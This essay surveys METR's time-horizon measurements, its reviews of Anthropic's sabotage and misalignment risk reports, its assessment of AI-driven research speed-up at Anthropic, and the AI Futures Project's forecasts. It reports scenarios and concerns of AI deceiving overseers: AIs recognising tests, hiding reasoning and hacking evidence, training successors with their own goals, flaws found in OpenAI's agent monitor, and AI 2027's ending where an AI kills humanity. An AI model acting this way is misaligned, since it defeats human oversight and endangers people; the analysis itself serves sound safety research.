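The models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. How bad this is depends on how often human researchers' proposals would have passed the same test. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical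 arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and nobody has an automatic way to check whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

This is also the main reason to doubt that horizons carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam reconstructed the METR side from models' scores on another index. Part of the gap may also come from the human times, because a contractor who is new to a project needs longer than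 an employee who knows it well. But even if the ratios are off by a few-fold, the remaining gap is large and matters a lot for forecasts based on these horizons, such as those by the AI Futures Project.

### Reviewing Anthropic's own risk reports

METR measures models' time horizons from the outside, but since 2025 it has also examined companies' arguments that their models are safe, most often Anthropic's. The first result was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared unredacted drafts. METR thought the exercise was close to the kind of scrutiny it wanted, but admitted that its practices would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

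METR followed with a tougher review in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR replied, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR considered too small and badly framed to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

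METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented.

### Measuring the speed-up inside Anthropic

METR then investigated the possibility that Anthropic had overlooked. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline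 individual requests, and that METR neither asked to try unreleased models itself nor was given the chance.

The results appeared on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's figures vary considerably:

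| Basis | Speed-up | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of most of the team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | Public and redacted evidence together |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in AECI since October 2025 |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same growth under other assumptions |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times | Growth on a wider set of models |
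| Informal staff polls | About 12 times | How much faster staff felt at their own work |

The 1.4 is hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The staff polls measure something different. An engineer who writes code twelve times faster still has to wait for training runs, and many quick experiments lead nowhere. People also judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced open-source programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer.

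METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers reported early signs of such contributions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

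Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the evaluators' conclusions, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up research could make the race worse. But as AI becomes more useful for AI research, the reason for secrecy grows stronger, and so does the public's need for the evidence.

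Even so, the project gave outsiders information they would not otherwise have had. In its public report in August, Anthropic said only that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

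### From short visits to embedded assessors

A short investigation leaves gaps even when the company cooperates. METR used the word "brief" in the title of its August 2026 inquiry into the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators who arrive after an incident also depend on the records a company has kept and agrees to show them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, separately spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

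Embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access inside a company similar to an employee's, are meant to close such gaps. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun to give such access to a six-member team from METR. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

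Removing Anthropic's veto is an improvement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out five days later under older terms that had let Anthropic block it completely. Anthropic redacted nothing from it, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. It is less clear how narrow redactions will be in practice, given how much Anthropic removed from the November assessment.

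OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delay could matter as much as redaction, because if time horizons double every 3.6 months, a report held back for that long may describe models with half the time horizon of the newest ones.

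### Is METR independent enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies embed evaluators such as METR, citing bank supervision as a precedent. Soon afterward, in September 2026, Gyges argued that METR could not fill that role.

Much of the case rests on social ties that METR itself discloses. It has said that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works out of Constellation, a shared workspace that also hosts some company staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such connections would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's finances raise a similar worry. Free tokens are worth a lot of money, and Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded the RAND programme that gave METR ten million dollars. Gyges suspects everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having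 no proof.

The other objections are practical. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

METR's record is good evidence against the suspicion that it would go easy on its friends, because it has published findings that an evaluator trying to protect Anthropic would have had little reason to publish. In its May review, METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not support Anthropic's conclusion, and in its November review it questioned whether Anthropic had correctly reported its position on its own warning threshold. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. It reported that one member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and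 that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

Still, METR agreed in both reviews that the risk was low. It is much easier to criticise an argument while accepting its conclusion than to announce that a company's most valuable model is too dangerous to use, and neither review shows what METR would do if it believed a model was that dangerous. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, but disclosing that pressure does not remove it.

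The November assessment mostly supports Gyges on staffing. Two and a half people can answer one well-chosen question in eleven weeks, but they cannot monitor a company of thousands. Much of Gyges's objection, though, is to Amodei's comparison. Gyges blames METR for not correcting Amodei, although METR had already written that it did not claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR makes more sense as a source of evidence than as a supervisor, and evidence can be useful even when those who gather it cannot act on it.

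METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill and cannot demand the redacted evidence, but Congress could do so with a subpoena. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but backed a suggestion by Kelsey Piper, the journalist who exposed OpenAI's exit papers, that Congress subpoena the company.

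## Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project uses measurements like METR's to forecast what happens next.

His argument starts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he compared the people at these companies today to managers with AI employees. After automation, they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and they would rely on the AIs' explanations to know what was happening. Any AIs that had picked up goals of their own would also be training their successors.

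Kokotajlo thinks people are losing the ability to notice this. AI systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave otherwise. Developers have been able to follow a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes out, but he thinks this is coming to an end. Systems that are very good at hacking might also be able to hide the evidence.

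Few people outside the industry have thought any of this through in detail, and vague warnings give them little to check or dispute. Kokotajlo therefore writes out a specific scenario, with dates and numbers, so that others can say which step they reject and everyone can later see who was right.

### What 2026 Looks Like

He first tried this in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT appeared, in an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists the essay's main successes. He predicted that models would reason by writing out intermediate steps, and that developers would get better answers by spending more computing power on each one. He also predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs.

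He got other things wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that never came. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-wrote *AI 2027* and so is not a neutral judge, but these predictions are easy to check. The record is impressive for 2021, but it rests on one essay, which stopped short of AI that outperforms people at research, where the past offers much less guidance.

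### AI 2027

The essay promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, which limited what he could say in public. The sequel came out on 3 April 2025, a year after he resigned. His co-authors were Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Eli Lifland and Alexander. Lifland is a forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, and Alexander rewrote the material in a livelier style.

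They started from the present and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a scenario, and on comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025, its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. They then become good enough at coding to speed up the company's own research. In 2027, Agent-2 and Agent-3 automate most of that research and speed up progress tenfold. This leads to Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and superintelligence follows within months. Meanwhile, China steals the leading American model and stays close behind, which gives both countries a reason to cut corners on safety.

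The most important step is from coding to research. An AI that only writes code lets researchers run more experiments, but people still choose the experiments and interpret the results. Once AI also does those tasks well, each generation of AI can speed up work on the next.

The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, the AI waits until there are enough robots to keep industry going without people, then kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the US combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. The combined team switches to a design whose reasoning people can still read, catches the misalignment and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small group of company leaders and government officials, who end up with power over everyone else. The authors wrote this ending second because they wanted a more hopeful one, and they did not recommend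 either.

A scenario this detailed is bound to be wrong somewhere. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that working through specifics is useful even when a particular one is unlikely.

### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected AGI in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note to say that 2027 had been their most likely single year, or mode, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is the date by which they thought there was an even chance. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail of later years, as in this made-up example:

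| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 18% | 53% |
| 2029 | 12% | 65% |
| 2030 | 10% | 75% |
| Later, spread over many years | 25% | 100% |

In this distribution, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 65% chance that the event comes later, and the median falls in 2028. Kokotajlo's own forecast was similar. His median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but his mode remained 2027. The others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

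### How the forecasts moved

The project has since published forecasts for several different milestones:

- Automated Coder: a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

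Kokotajlo's forecasts make sense only when each date stays attached to its milestone:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| 16 August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| 30 September 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
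| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| 27 November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released with the December 2025 forecast, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The forecasters' own views changed less, because they had never simply adopted the earlier model's results. That earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than Automated Coder, when Lifland's personal median was 2030.

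By April 2026 coding agents had improved faster than the team expected. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030. He later wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that much of his remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo was "a pure vibes-level difference".

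Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened the forecasts only slightly but changed the method. They wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would do. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

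U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here U₀ is today's uplift, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.2, the date would be May 2029. So this method also depends on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well, though a large error in it moves the date by only a year.

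The team also checks how closely events have followed *AI 2027*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August they put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario's section on coding automation in early 2026 had held up well, but its prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 had not come true. The largest error was on public opinion, where the survey they had chosen as a measure showed no rise in how much people cared about AI.

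### The November 2026 update

The largest change came five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

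By METR's figures, Anthropic's pace had risen by 90%, and AI accounted for about 80% of that rise. AI alone had therefore raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive on the team. The team had pushed its dates back in December 2025 mainly because it expected smaller speed-ups at this stage, and the new figure undercut that reason.

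The team also calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of the scenario. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, explains that the team had to use a model to reconstruct the scenario's trend, which reached 1.7 only in about April 2027. Events could therefore be behind the scenario on most measures but ahead of it on the one that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

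The team used several methods to turn this into a date. One depends on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | Median February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
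| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks, because they all rely on recent evidence from one company. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders also have to trust METR about how much AI contributed to the speed-up. The team admitted that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

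### Objections to the forecasts

In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. One of its main targets was a version of the forecast in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. The starting horizon has little effect on the forecast. Ten doublings take about 29 months and twenty take about 39, so starting with a horizon a thousand times shorter delays a target ten doublings away by only about ten months. titotal argued that *AI 2027* had not justified such a powerful assumption and that the curve fitted past data badly.

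Lifland agreed that the model had flaws, and the team corrected some of them, but he still thought accelerating growth was plausible. An AI that could do tasks of any length as reliably as people would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must at some point rise faster than steady doubling. This is a decent reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show when the acceleration would start or how strong it would be. The team had given shrinking doubling times a weight of only about 45%, though it also assumed in every case that AI would speed up research.

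titotal was largely right about the model. In August 2026 Lifland was glad that he had not trusted its date, and the new model no longer relies on time horizons alone. But progress since then has been closer to what the forecasters expected than to what a cautious reader of the critique might have concluded. METR's latest doubling time is about half its 2025 figure, and the forecasters now expect AI that can take over research, a harder milestone than coding, before the date the old model gave for a superhuman coder.

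Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a more basic disagreement with Kokotajlo. In the debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. They differ mainly over whether AI researchers could keep improving AI very quickly with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil accepts that better AI would use those resources more efficiently, but doubts the evidence that these gains would compound for long enough to produce ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo answered that faster research would soon remove current weaknesses, such as the large amount of data that models need in order to learn.

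Neither of them can settle this with today's evidence, because nobody has yet automated AI research and observed what follows. They disagree less about what to do than their dates suggest. Both think the world needs a serious plan, and a 20% chance of something this dangerous within about two years would justify a lot of preparation. Patel's summary that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 slightly overstates what Kokotajlo said, because his "slightly more likely than not" was about automated AI research.

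Tadepalli (2026) makes a related objection to the November update in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR's evidence concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It does not show whether an AI that excels at AI research would quickly learn to outdo experts in fields where data is scarce, which many people with later forecasts doubt.

Tadepalli also questions how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments, which a company has good reason to increase when its researchers become more productive. Staff reports of large gains also imply odd choices. If AI made researchers seven times faster, Tadepalli calculates, Anthropic should fire 98% of them before giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40%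 of their colleagues, which implies a factor of only about 1.3. That figure probably understates AI's total contribution, because the researchers were comparing current models with an older one, not with having no AI.

This objection most weakens the February 2027 estimate, which assumes that AI caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. The forecasts for later in 2027 depend only on the recent pace continuing, whatever caused it, though a one-off increase in experiments might not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. This seems sensible, because the METR report is a good reason to take 2027 seriously but a weak one for treating it as the default.

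### What Kokotajlo wants done

On 9 July 2026 the project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the earlier scenario, it is a recommendation. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by agreeing on severe limits to AI progress and robot production. The average person still becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s, partly through a payment called the Citizen's Dividend.

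A reader, Csaba Tóth, objected in the comments that the plan seems to assume political leaders will see AI the way safety researchers do by 2028. Tóth also thought a frightened US government might take over the AI companies, an option missing from the scenario. This criticism is fair because a government that believed superintelligence was near would have strong reasons not to leave it in private hands.

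The plan assumed that, without government action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Four months later, the same team estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at almost everything before 2028. If that estimate is right, a treaty negotiated at normal diplomatic speed would probably come too late. In November the team therefore called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement.

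Kokotajlo's requests to the Senate subcommittee on 30 September were more modest. He asked for far more transparency and cited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as an example of how little outsiders can see. METR had only six days on the premises and could look into only one of several incidents. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

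He also wanted companies to move computing power away from AI research. Recent estimates suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for it. Cutting this to, for example, 10% would slow the race to automate research and leave more for customers and safety work. The cut would certainly hurt, but a fixed percentage restricts research less as companies buy more chips. Once a company had five times as much computing power, 10% of it would equal half of what it has today. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as AI research, and companies would have a strong incentive to label it as something else. Kokotajlo suggested judging the policy by whether the companies' progress towards automated research visibly slowed.
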